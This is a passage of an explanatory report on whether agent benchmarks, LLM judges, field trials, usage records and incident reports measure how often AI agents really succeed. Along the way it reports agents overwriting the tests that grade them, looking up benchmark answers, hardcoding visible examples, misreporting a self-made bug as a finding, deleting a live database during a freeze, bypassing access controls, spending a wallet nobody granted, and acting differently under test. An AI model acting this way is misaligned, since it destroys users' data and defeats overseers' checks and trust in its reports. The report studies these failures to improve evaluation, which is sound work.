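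They applied the checklist to SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and none met every standard for reporting results. The table shows some of the faults they measured.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible requests | 38% for doing nothing |
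| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | 100% possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The graders accept irrelevant extra text and some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

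In τ-bench, some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The database should then end up unchanged, so an agent that never replies passes those tasks. Such an agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent using GPT-4o.

A good agent passes the same tasks by checking the booking and explaining why it can't make the change, so the 38% doesn't mean that other agents' scores are 38 points too high. But final-state grading, which ThinkingBox also uses, can't distinguish that agent from one that stays silent unless the test also checks the reply.

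The do-nothing agent also gets the same result on a task every time, so its pass^k stays at 38% for any number of repetitions k. It scores higher than the GPT-4o agent at every k.

Zhu and colleagues also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a particular command in the database's log without checking that the database had executed it. This made scores 32.5 points too high. For another type, agents could reach a forbidden server through a shortcut in the test network, and closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. Repeated runs did help find the shortcut, because the agents passed so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug.

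### Runs that the grader skipped

Sometimes a run counts as a failure because the grader never examined it. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, investigated a 13-point gap on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard that made a harness written for τ-bench appear much better than a general-purpose one. The comparison covered nine models and the 41 τ-bench airline tasks whose reference solutions use the database.

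τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, for instance when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose harness often sent a closing message and quit before that happened, and the leaderboard recorded a failure. The grader examined only 51% of this harness's runs, compared with 98% of the other's.

Liu replayed the agents' saved actions and graded them under τ-bench's own rule. The general-purpose harness's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, so the new score still has the weakness that the do-nothing agent exposed. On tasks that require a change, the rate rose from 28% to 33%. In all 23 newly passed runs on those tasks, the agent had made the required change.

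More runs would have reproduced the false gap, because the harness would have kept ending its conversations the same way. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning in October 2026, but did not change the scores. Rabanser and colleagues used a tool-calling harness for τ-bench, so this error probably had little effect on their reliability scores.

Regrading old runs can introduce new errors. Liu found that τ²-bench's regrading program misread four files of telecom results and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points, but still printed a normal-looking success rate for each file.

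### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

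- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One task concerns Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A correct fix fails unless it includes a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't request. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three.
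- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because o3 had difficulty with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve from their descriptions, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

OpenAI's method of choosing problems also made it more likely to find overly strict tests than lenient ones. A test that accepts wrong fixes produces more successes, so its problem was less likely to be among the 138 chosen. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found agents passing without a correct fix on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. Errors from strict and lenient tests can offset each other, so an average score can look plausible even when many individual grades are wrong.

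Repeated runs helped OpenAI decide which problems to examine, but they couldn't show whether the test or the model was at fault. The engineers found no serious fault in 56 of the 138 problems.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that a model has seen benchmark problems or answers in its training data. SWE-bench comes from public software projects, which many AI developers use to train models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require an `edit_only` parameter that the task doesn't explicitly request. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

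OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced reference solutions or exact task details for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and its questions could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and manually reviewed the strongest examples it published.

Contamination raises scores and can also make an agent look more reliable, since the agent may reproduce the same memorized fix in every run. Testing on problems written after the model was trained is a better check than running the old ones more times.

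OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them faulty (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 faulty (34.1%).

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed 19.7%. Even by the lower estimate of how many tasks were faulty, they passed faulty tasks that made up at least 7.7% of all tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete work, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of tasks. In other cases, a model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task description left out.

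### Shortcuts to a high score

Agents with internet access can look up answers during a test, even if they haven't memorized them. Kapoor and colleagues used automated analysis to inspect logs from 21,730 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found many agents searching for the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. A grader that checks only the final answer will pass an agent each time it finds the answer this way.

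The logs also showed a fault that lowered scores. In AssistantBench, which tests web research, agents are instructed not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, found enough information to answer correctly but didn't answer because they weren't sure it was sufficient.

Fitting a solution to visible examples is another shortcut. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs or analyzing databases. For each job, the coding agent received written requirements and two examples to test its work on. The researchers then graded the finished agent on six hidden cases.

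Eleven of the 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch produced one that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50 attempts, so a high score on the visible examples was no sign of a better agent. One of the 11 had the two visible examples written into its code.

The hidden cases were designed to cover requirements that the examples left out, so the low scores reflect incomplete work as well as overfitting to the examples. Other tasks, in which coding agents improved an existing agent, provide a fairer comparison because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The improved agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. One of them used keywords to recognize the visible task types and apply ready-made instructions. It gained 59.4 points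 on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

Wang and colleagues also repeated some of the builds. Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three attempts at a database agent scored 99 on the visible examples but only 11.0 and 6.5 on the hidden cases. Rerunning those agents on the visible examples would have confirmed the 99 without revealing the low scores on new cases.

### How accurate are LLM judges?

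LLM judges can pass failed runs or fail successful ones. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared expert labels for 1,302 web-agent runs with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and of the benchmarks' own grading rules. Precision is the share of a grader's passes that were real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the grader passed. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of successes the grader reported to real successes.

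| Grader | Precision | Recall | Reported successes per real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% | 1.40 |

The GPT-4o judge had the highest precision of the 12 judges, but about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. The rules missed 44% of the real successes. For example, a rule may accept only one particular advertisement and reject another that meets the request equally well.

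Newer judges can be too strict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 of the same runs. The general-purpose language models had a precision of 77–89% but a recall of only 35–65%, so they reported fewer successes than the experts did. They were given shortened text and no screenshots, which may be why they missed some successes. An agent's score could therefore fall just because a company changed its judge.

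*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 combinations of judging method and model with human labels on 931 runs of smartphone agents. The judges matched the human labels about 76–91% of the time, and an agent's ranking changed by up to 13 places depending on the judge.

Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% of the runs, but a single annotator may still be more accurate than the best judge, because two people disagree when only one of them makes a mistake. If their mistakes are independent, each is right about 94% of the time, slightly more often than the judge.

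The same study looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such runs, including 30 successes that the methods rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78, including 71 failures that the methods accepted. GPT-5-mini often relied too heavily on the last screenshot and missed evidence from earlier in the run, while Qwen2.5-VL overlooked conditions such as choosing the "nearest" parking lot. A majority vote among methods that use the same model would not correct these errors.

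Earlier research has also found that LLM judges can favor an answer because of its position in a comparison, because of its length, or because the same model wrote it. This self-preference is a concern in *AgentSWE*, where GPT-5.6 Sol graded the agents built from scratch and was also one of the five models that built them. It came third, so any self-preference was not enough to put it first.

Judges may do better with narrow questions. *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) splits each task into specific criteria, such as whether a restaurant is within 500 meters, and reports a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.81 from its human evaluation. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with the accuracy percentages above.

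### Finding errors that repetition can't

Some checks take little effort. Zhu and colleagues recommend running a program that is known to solve the task, which should always pass. Running an agent that does nothing is also useful, because it should normally fail. Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader examined, which would have revealed that the gap between the two harnesses was false.

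For an LLM judge, the evaluator can have people label a random sample of runs and use the sample to estimate s and f. The earlier formula then gives the true success rate:

p = (measured success rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the hotel company's judge passes 90% of correct runs and 20% of incorrect ones, giving a measured success rate of 76%. The true rate is (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 80%. The measured rate is only four points too low, but 4% of all runs are failures that the judge passed and another 8% are successes that it rejected. The company still needs a person to check the bookings to find out which guests didn't get their room.

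## What do field trials, usage records and incidents show?

Randomized trials provide the strongest evidence from deployment because they compare similar work done with and without the agent. Usage records, companies' own claims and reports of single incidents are progressively weaker evidence of how often an agent works.

### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor that includes an agent.

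The researchers compared how long the jobs took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer to finish the jobs when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. A company that relied on their impressions would have wrongly concluded that the tools were saving time.

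A major strength of the trial is that the programmers defined each job before the coin toss. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Those counts can rise because an AI tool writes longer code or people split the same work into smaller pieces.

However, the setting was unusual. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The programmers already knew the projects very well, only 44% had used Cursor before, and they reported their own working times. Becker and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that AI slows down other programmers or that later models would slow programmers down. The trial measured people and tools together, so it doesn't give a success rate for the agent.

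METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Negative numbers mean the jobs took less time with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, original programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable because some programmers and jobs were missing from the study. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some jobs they didn't want to do without it. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

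Suppose every job takes two hours without AI, and AI cuts half of the jobs to one hour but makes no difference to the rest. The true time saving is 25%. If programmers leave half of the jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 17%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long a job took, because some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running. One programmer didn't finish any of the jobs they were assigned to do without AI. METR is now considering shorter, better-paid trials and trials that assign each person to work either with AI or without it throughout. The second design would stop programmers from holding back particular jobs, but recruiting people would be even harder and the trial would be less likely to detect an effect.

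Surveys avoid these difficulties but again rely on people's impressions, which can be mistaken. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when the trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial had different participants, and value isn't the same as speed, but METR sees tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as reported. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

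Other trials of AI coding tools have had conflicting results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, cites some randomized field experiments that found no significant change in the number of accepted pull requests and another that found a significant increase.

### Agents that talk to customers

Customer service is easier to study because a company can randomly assign thousands of customers without asking them to give anything up. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) compares T-Tech's new support agent with the company's older scripted bot. The agent answers questions about a referral program and can look up customers' records but not change them. The test ran for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations in each group.

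| | Older bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer made contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

Operators also spent 30.4% less time per customer. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, experts found critical errors in about five (0.7%), below the company's limit of 5%.

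Stoianov and colleagues point out that a closed conversation isn't necessarily a solved problem. A stricter measure would count only conversations that closed without an operator and where the customer didn't return within 48 hours. If both percentages cover the same conversations, that share is between 52% and 71% for the agent and between 29% and 63% for the bot. The ranges overlap because the figures don't show how many returning customers had been served without an operator. The agent's lower error rate makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

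The test shows that the agent did better than the old bot, but not how it would compare with human operators. The A/B tests in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) use both a human-only service and an older bot as baselines. The same operators handle escalated chats in both groups, so differences in staff can't explain the results.

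*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing an agent with human workers at the shopping platform Taobao. Wang, Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise the agent on standard requests and handle other requests themselves. Another 345 workers handled all requests themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats from August 2024.

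On the standard requests, chats were shorter with the agent, and customers came back about the same problem roughly as often as before, but they gave substantially lower ratings. Only 17% of chats in the study received a rating, so most customers' opinions are unknown, though the response rate was similar in both groups.

Supervisors could usually rescue a chat when the agent faced a problem it couldn't handle, but they had less success once the customer was frustrated. This comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result because the experiment didn't control which customers became frustrated, and their chats may have been harder from the start. The supervisors also gave more attention to the requests they handled themselves, a benefit that a test of the agent alone would miss.

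### What usage records can reveal

Developers can record far more work than any trial covers, but their records seldom show whether the work was correct. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses sessions from its coding agent Claude Code and 998,481 tool calls from agents its customers built.

In Claude Code, half of all turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length of the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

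These figures are good evidence of how people supervise the agent, but they don't measure how often it succeeds. A user may interrupt to correct a mistake, or because the agent has already helped enough. Nobody would interrupt the hotel agent that confirmed the quiet room without changing the booking, so the records would show a normal, completed turn.

The tool calls are even harder to interpret because Anthropic can't link them into complete sessions. Claude itself classified 73% of the calls as apparently involving a person in some way and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in this sample, as apparently irreversible. Anthropic can't tell how many of those 8,000 were mistakes or whether some took place in a simulation.

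Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to assess whether users achieved their goals in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A "verified" success also required firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. Among users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task, 28–33% of sessions were verified successes, and 91–92% were at least partly successful.

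The choice of definition therefore changes the result by about 60 percentage points. The strict measure leaves out successes that nobody confirmed, and it can include failures, since faulty code sometimes passes tests. Anthropic couldn't see whether people later used the code.

Trends in usage records can also have more than one explanation. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. The agent may have produced fewer bugs, but users were also doing more work of other kinds, with the share of sessions spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubling.

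Usage records are more useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unexpected misbehavior from how users respond. This works only when the user notices that something is wrong, and the hotel guest would not have noticed.

### What company claims leave out

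A company announcing good results often gives one favorable number without the information needed to interpret it:

- Baseline: if a hotel's agent closes 80% of chats without staff, that is a large improvement on a bot that closed 40% and no improvement on one that closed 80%.
- Denominator: an agent that solves 90% of the requests it keeps, but passes half of all requests to staff, solves only 45% of the total.
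- Escalated cases: a company can reduce the number of replies that offer a human without reducing the number of customers who need one.
- Failed pilots: if a useless agent goes on trial at 20 hotels, complaints will still fall by chance at about ten of them, and the supplier can publish those ten.

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports an A/B test of a conversational assistant. The share of replies that transferred users to a person at their request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, but the overall rate of handoffs to people fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. A company could advertise the first result as a 45% reduction in escalations. The paper doesn't claim that the assistant reduced handoffs.

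Anthropic's autonomy study reports that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic staff doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The main text does not give the starting success rate or the number of tasks. Without the starting rate, readers cannot tell whether success rose from 5% to 10%, for example, or from 45% to 90%.

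The baseline is an earlier version of the same product, so the claim doesn't show how staff would have done without the agent. Staff chose the tasks, so these may have changed, and anyone who stopped using the agent would no longer appear in the data. People intervened several times per session, so the success was partly theirs. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent made fewer mistakes or that people trusted it more.

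The improvement is plausible because models advanced quickly in those months, but another company can't use the claim to estimate how often the agent would succeed for its own staff.

### Does the CLEAR score predict success in production?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes a score called CLEAR, which combines cost, latency (response time), efficacy, assurance (security and following policy) and reliability. The paper is often quoted for claiming that CLEAR predicts "production success" better than accuracy does, with a correlation of 0.83 for CLEAR and 0.41 for accuracy.

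In the study, fifteen people who lead AI deployments at companies each looked at results from 40 tasks and rated how ready the agents were for deployment, from 1 to 5. The correlation is therefore between CLEAR scores and expert opinion, and the study didn't measure success in production. The agreement is unsurprising because the experts gave most weight to reliability, policy compliance and cost, all of which are part of the score.

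The statistics are also unclear. Mehta gives a p-value of 0.03 for the correlation of 0.41, meaning a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 3% of the time if there were no real relationship. Those two figures imply roughly 28 data points, but the study had six agents, 15 experts and 40 tasks per expert.

The abstract also reports as a finding that success fell from 60% on one run to 25% over eight runs, but the main text cites τ-bench for these numbers. The 37% gap between laboratory and production performance that the paper mentions also comes from other researchers.

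Success rates fell much less in Mehta's own test. Six agents attempted 300 business tasks and succeeded in 68.7–74.1% of single runs. They attempted 60 of those tasks ten times each, and their scores for succeeding eight times in a row were 52.1–72.8%. Mehta calls this measure pass@8, although it corresponds to pass^8.

One agent's eight-run score, 72.8%, is higher than its single-run score of 70.3%. This could happen if the 60 repeated tasks were easier than the full set, but the paper describes the change as a 10.8% drop. The paper reasonably argues that companies should consider cost and reliability as well as accuracy, but its numbers are not good evidence of how agents perform in use.

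### What incidents prove

One incident proves that an agent can fail in a particular way, just as one success proves that a task is feasible. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Lemkin was building a program with an agent from Replit. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes but discovered on the ninth day that the agent had deleted a live company database.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve recovery and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

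Other users have since lost data. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how a coding agent erased three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records further deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol, though an AI system wrote the entry's explanation.

These cases can't show how often agents delete data. If N is the number of sessions, K is the number of known incidents and d is the share of incidents that become known, then:

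incident rate = K / (d × N)

Two known deletions in 10,000 sessions would imply a rate of one in 5,000 if every deletion became known, and one in 500 if only a tenth did. In 100 million sessions, the same two deletions would imply one in 50 million or one in 5 million, respectively. Public reports rarely provide either the number of sessions or the share of deletions that become known.

OpenAI's disclosures have the same limitation. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model under test spent cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers hadn't given it.

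Both cases arose during OpenAI's own training or testing, so they aren't a sample of what customers experience. The large number of cases from May and June doesn't show that agents behaved worse in those months, because OpenAI may have run more tests then, searched those records more thoroughly, or not yet found later cases.

The number of incidents also depends on what a company chooses to publish. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI left out one incident because it resembled cases the company had already shared. In that incident, OpenAI's agents reportedly took over a German wiki and made over 15,000 edits, which could count as one incident or as thousands.

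METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more detail, so these counts don't show whose agents misbehave more often. Another 18 come from METR's own tests, from which staff picked the most interesting examples. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

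A company can still act on an incident without knowing how often such incidents happen. If the hotel company's agent only needs to edit special requests, the company can, with little effort or disruption, remove the agent's permission to delete bookings, even if such deletions are rare.

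## Do test scores predict results in use?

Few studies report both an agent's test score and a separate judgement of whether people could use its work. The main ones cover programming, freelance projects and the work of a research organization. In all three, agents with good test scores often produce work that people wouldn't accept without changes.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the results of SWE-bench Verified's unit tests with the decisions of maintainers, the programmers who choose which changes enter a project. Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, by five AI models. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and it counted patches that failed the tests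 as rejected.

Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also had them review 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure to correct the agents' results:

corrected acceptance rate = share of agent patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time therefore has a corrected rate of 50%.

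The rate at which maintainers accepted the models' patches was on average 35 percentage points below the test score, or 24 points below after the correction. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. Even with the correction, roughly four in ten passing patches would have been unacceptable.

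With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. At those two extremes, the average gap would be about 16 or 29 points, so uncertainty in the correction can't account for the whole gap.

The conditions were also unequal. Human programmers usually revise a patch after reviewers comment on it, but the agents had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the merged human patches, which would have made the agents look worse.

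Poor style was the only fault in some rejected patches, while others broke another part of the program or didn't fix the issue. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which unit tests largely miss, so test scores can fail to show progress as well as faults.

The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so a company can't just subtract 24 points from a benchmark score to predict how its own programmers would judge an agent. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

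METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) used much larger changes, averaging over 500 lines instead of 17. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 patches that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. Common problems included missing tests, poor formatting and poor code quality. With none of 15 acceptable, the true share of acceptable patches could still be up to about 18%, even if the 15 were a random sample. METR's own staff did this review, so the later study is better evidence of what maintainers want.

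These results make METR's 2025 developer trial a little less surprising. In that trial, programmers took longer when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index extends this kind of judgement to work that programs can't easily grade, such as animation, architecture and graphic design. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index has 240 projects from 23 freelance fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or an average of about 25 hours and $600 per project.

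The agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with the work of a paid professional. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The highest published rate has risen quickly:

| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
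|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | About 39 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | About 99 |

Anthropic published the November result, which Fable 5.2 achieved at high reasoning effort. The rise is far too large to be due to chance, but better models may not explain all of it, because the Center for AI Safety also used stronger harnesses for the July tests.

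High scores on narrower tests predicted these results poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 99.3% of τ²-bench's telecom runs, but in only 4.17% of freelance projects. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of runs on the sound airline tasks from τ-bench. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 6.3% of freelance projects. The telecom and airline scores may be accurate for customer service, but they are weak evidence of whether the same model can produce an acceptable animation.

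The index is closer to paid work than most benchmarks, but it is still a controlled test. Its projects are self-contained, and an evaluator takes the place of the client. A real client might change the brief after seeing a first draft, or accept a slightly worse result that arrives the same day.

The automation rate also differs from the share of working time an agent would save. Suppose a freelancer needs 25 hours to do a project and two hours to check an agent's attempt, and has to do the project from scratch if the attempt isn't good enough. At an automation rate of 2.5%, trying the agent first raises the average time to 26.4 hours. At 41.3%, it lowers the average to 16.7 hours. Trying the agent first saves time at rates above 8%, or at somewhat lower rates if the freelancer can reuse parts of a failed attempt.

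### An employer's own standard

The research organization Epoch AI tested agents on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 version of the test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data center research and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. The models got one attempt per task and no human help.

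Epoch's staff graded the work against a rubric of requirements based on what they expect from colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met about 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that the score therefore doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work.

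The models tended to meet the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who needed a sound conclusion would have had to find the mistake and repeat the experiment, however well the rest of the report met the rubric.

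The November version compared six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

An index averages skills that matter to different employers, so two models with different strengths can get the same overall score. Lee compared an earlier pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall index and in mathematics but trailed it by three points in software engineering. An employer who needed software engineering and relied on the overall score would have chosen the weaker model for that work.

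The 17-point gap is also uncertain. If the November version had about as many tasks as the October one, and the difference between the two models typically varied by 30 points from task to task, a 95% interval would extend about 20 points either side of the average difference, so the gap could be due to chance.

The models might also rank differently for other employers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. Although Epoch's result is good evidence about its own work, it is much weaker evidence about work at a law firm.

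One of Epoch's tests led to actual use. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated the step in its daily work. The test used the employer's own task and standard, which probably made the result easier to act on. But Hong and colleagues give no error rate for the charts the agent has made since.

### Why a score may not carry over

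An accurate test can still give a wrong prediction if its mix of tasks differs from the mix in live use, for example if difficult refund requests are more common in live use than in the test. A company can correct for this by weighting the success rate for each type of request by how often it receives that type.

Hidden standards are harder to correct for because the test doesn't measure them. Epoch gave the models many examples of its graphics, but Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer made a simple one. Similarly, final-state grading would always pass a hotel agent that entered the right room preference, even if its reply was so abrupt that the manager wouldn't want guests to see it.

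Anthropic's records of Claude Code suggest that users also change how they work with an agent as they gain experience. If hotel guests find that an agent handles simple requests well, they may trust it with harder ones, which could lower its success rate.

Model updates can make a good prediction out of date within months. The best rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 16.1% to 41.3% between July and November 2026, so a company that rejected agents in July because of a low score might have decided differently in November. The newest model in METR's maintainer study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not apply to later models.

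An agent may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Unusually tidy records or an artificial-sounding customer could reveal the test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs when it recognizes a test and in 5% when it doesn't, and it recognizes 80% of tests. The evaluator will measure a violation rate of 1.8%, but the rate in deployment will be 5% if the agent never mistakes real work for a test.

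### When tests understate an agent

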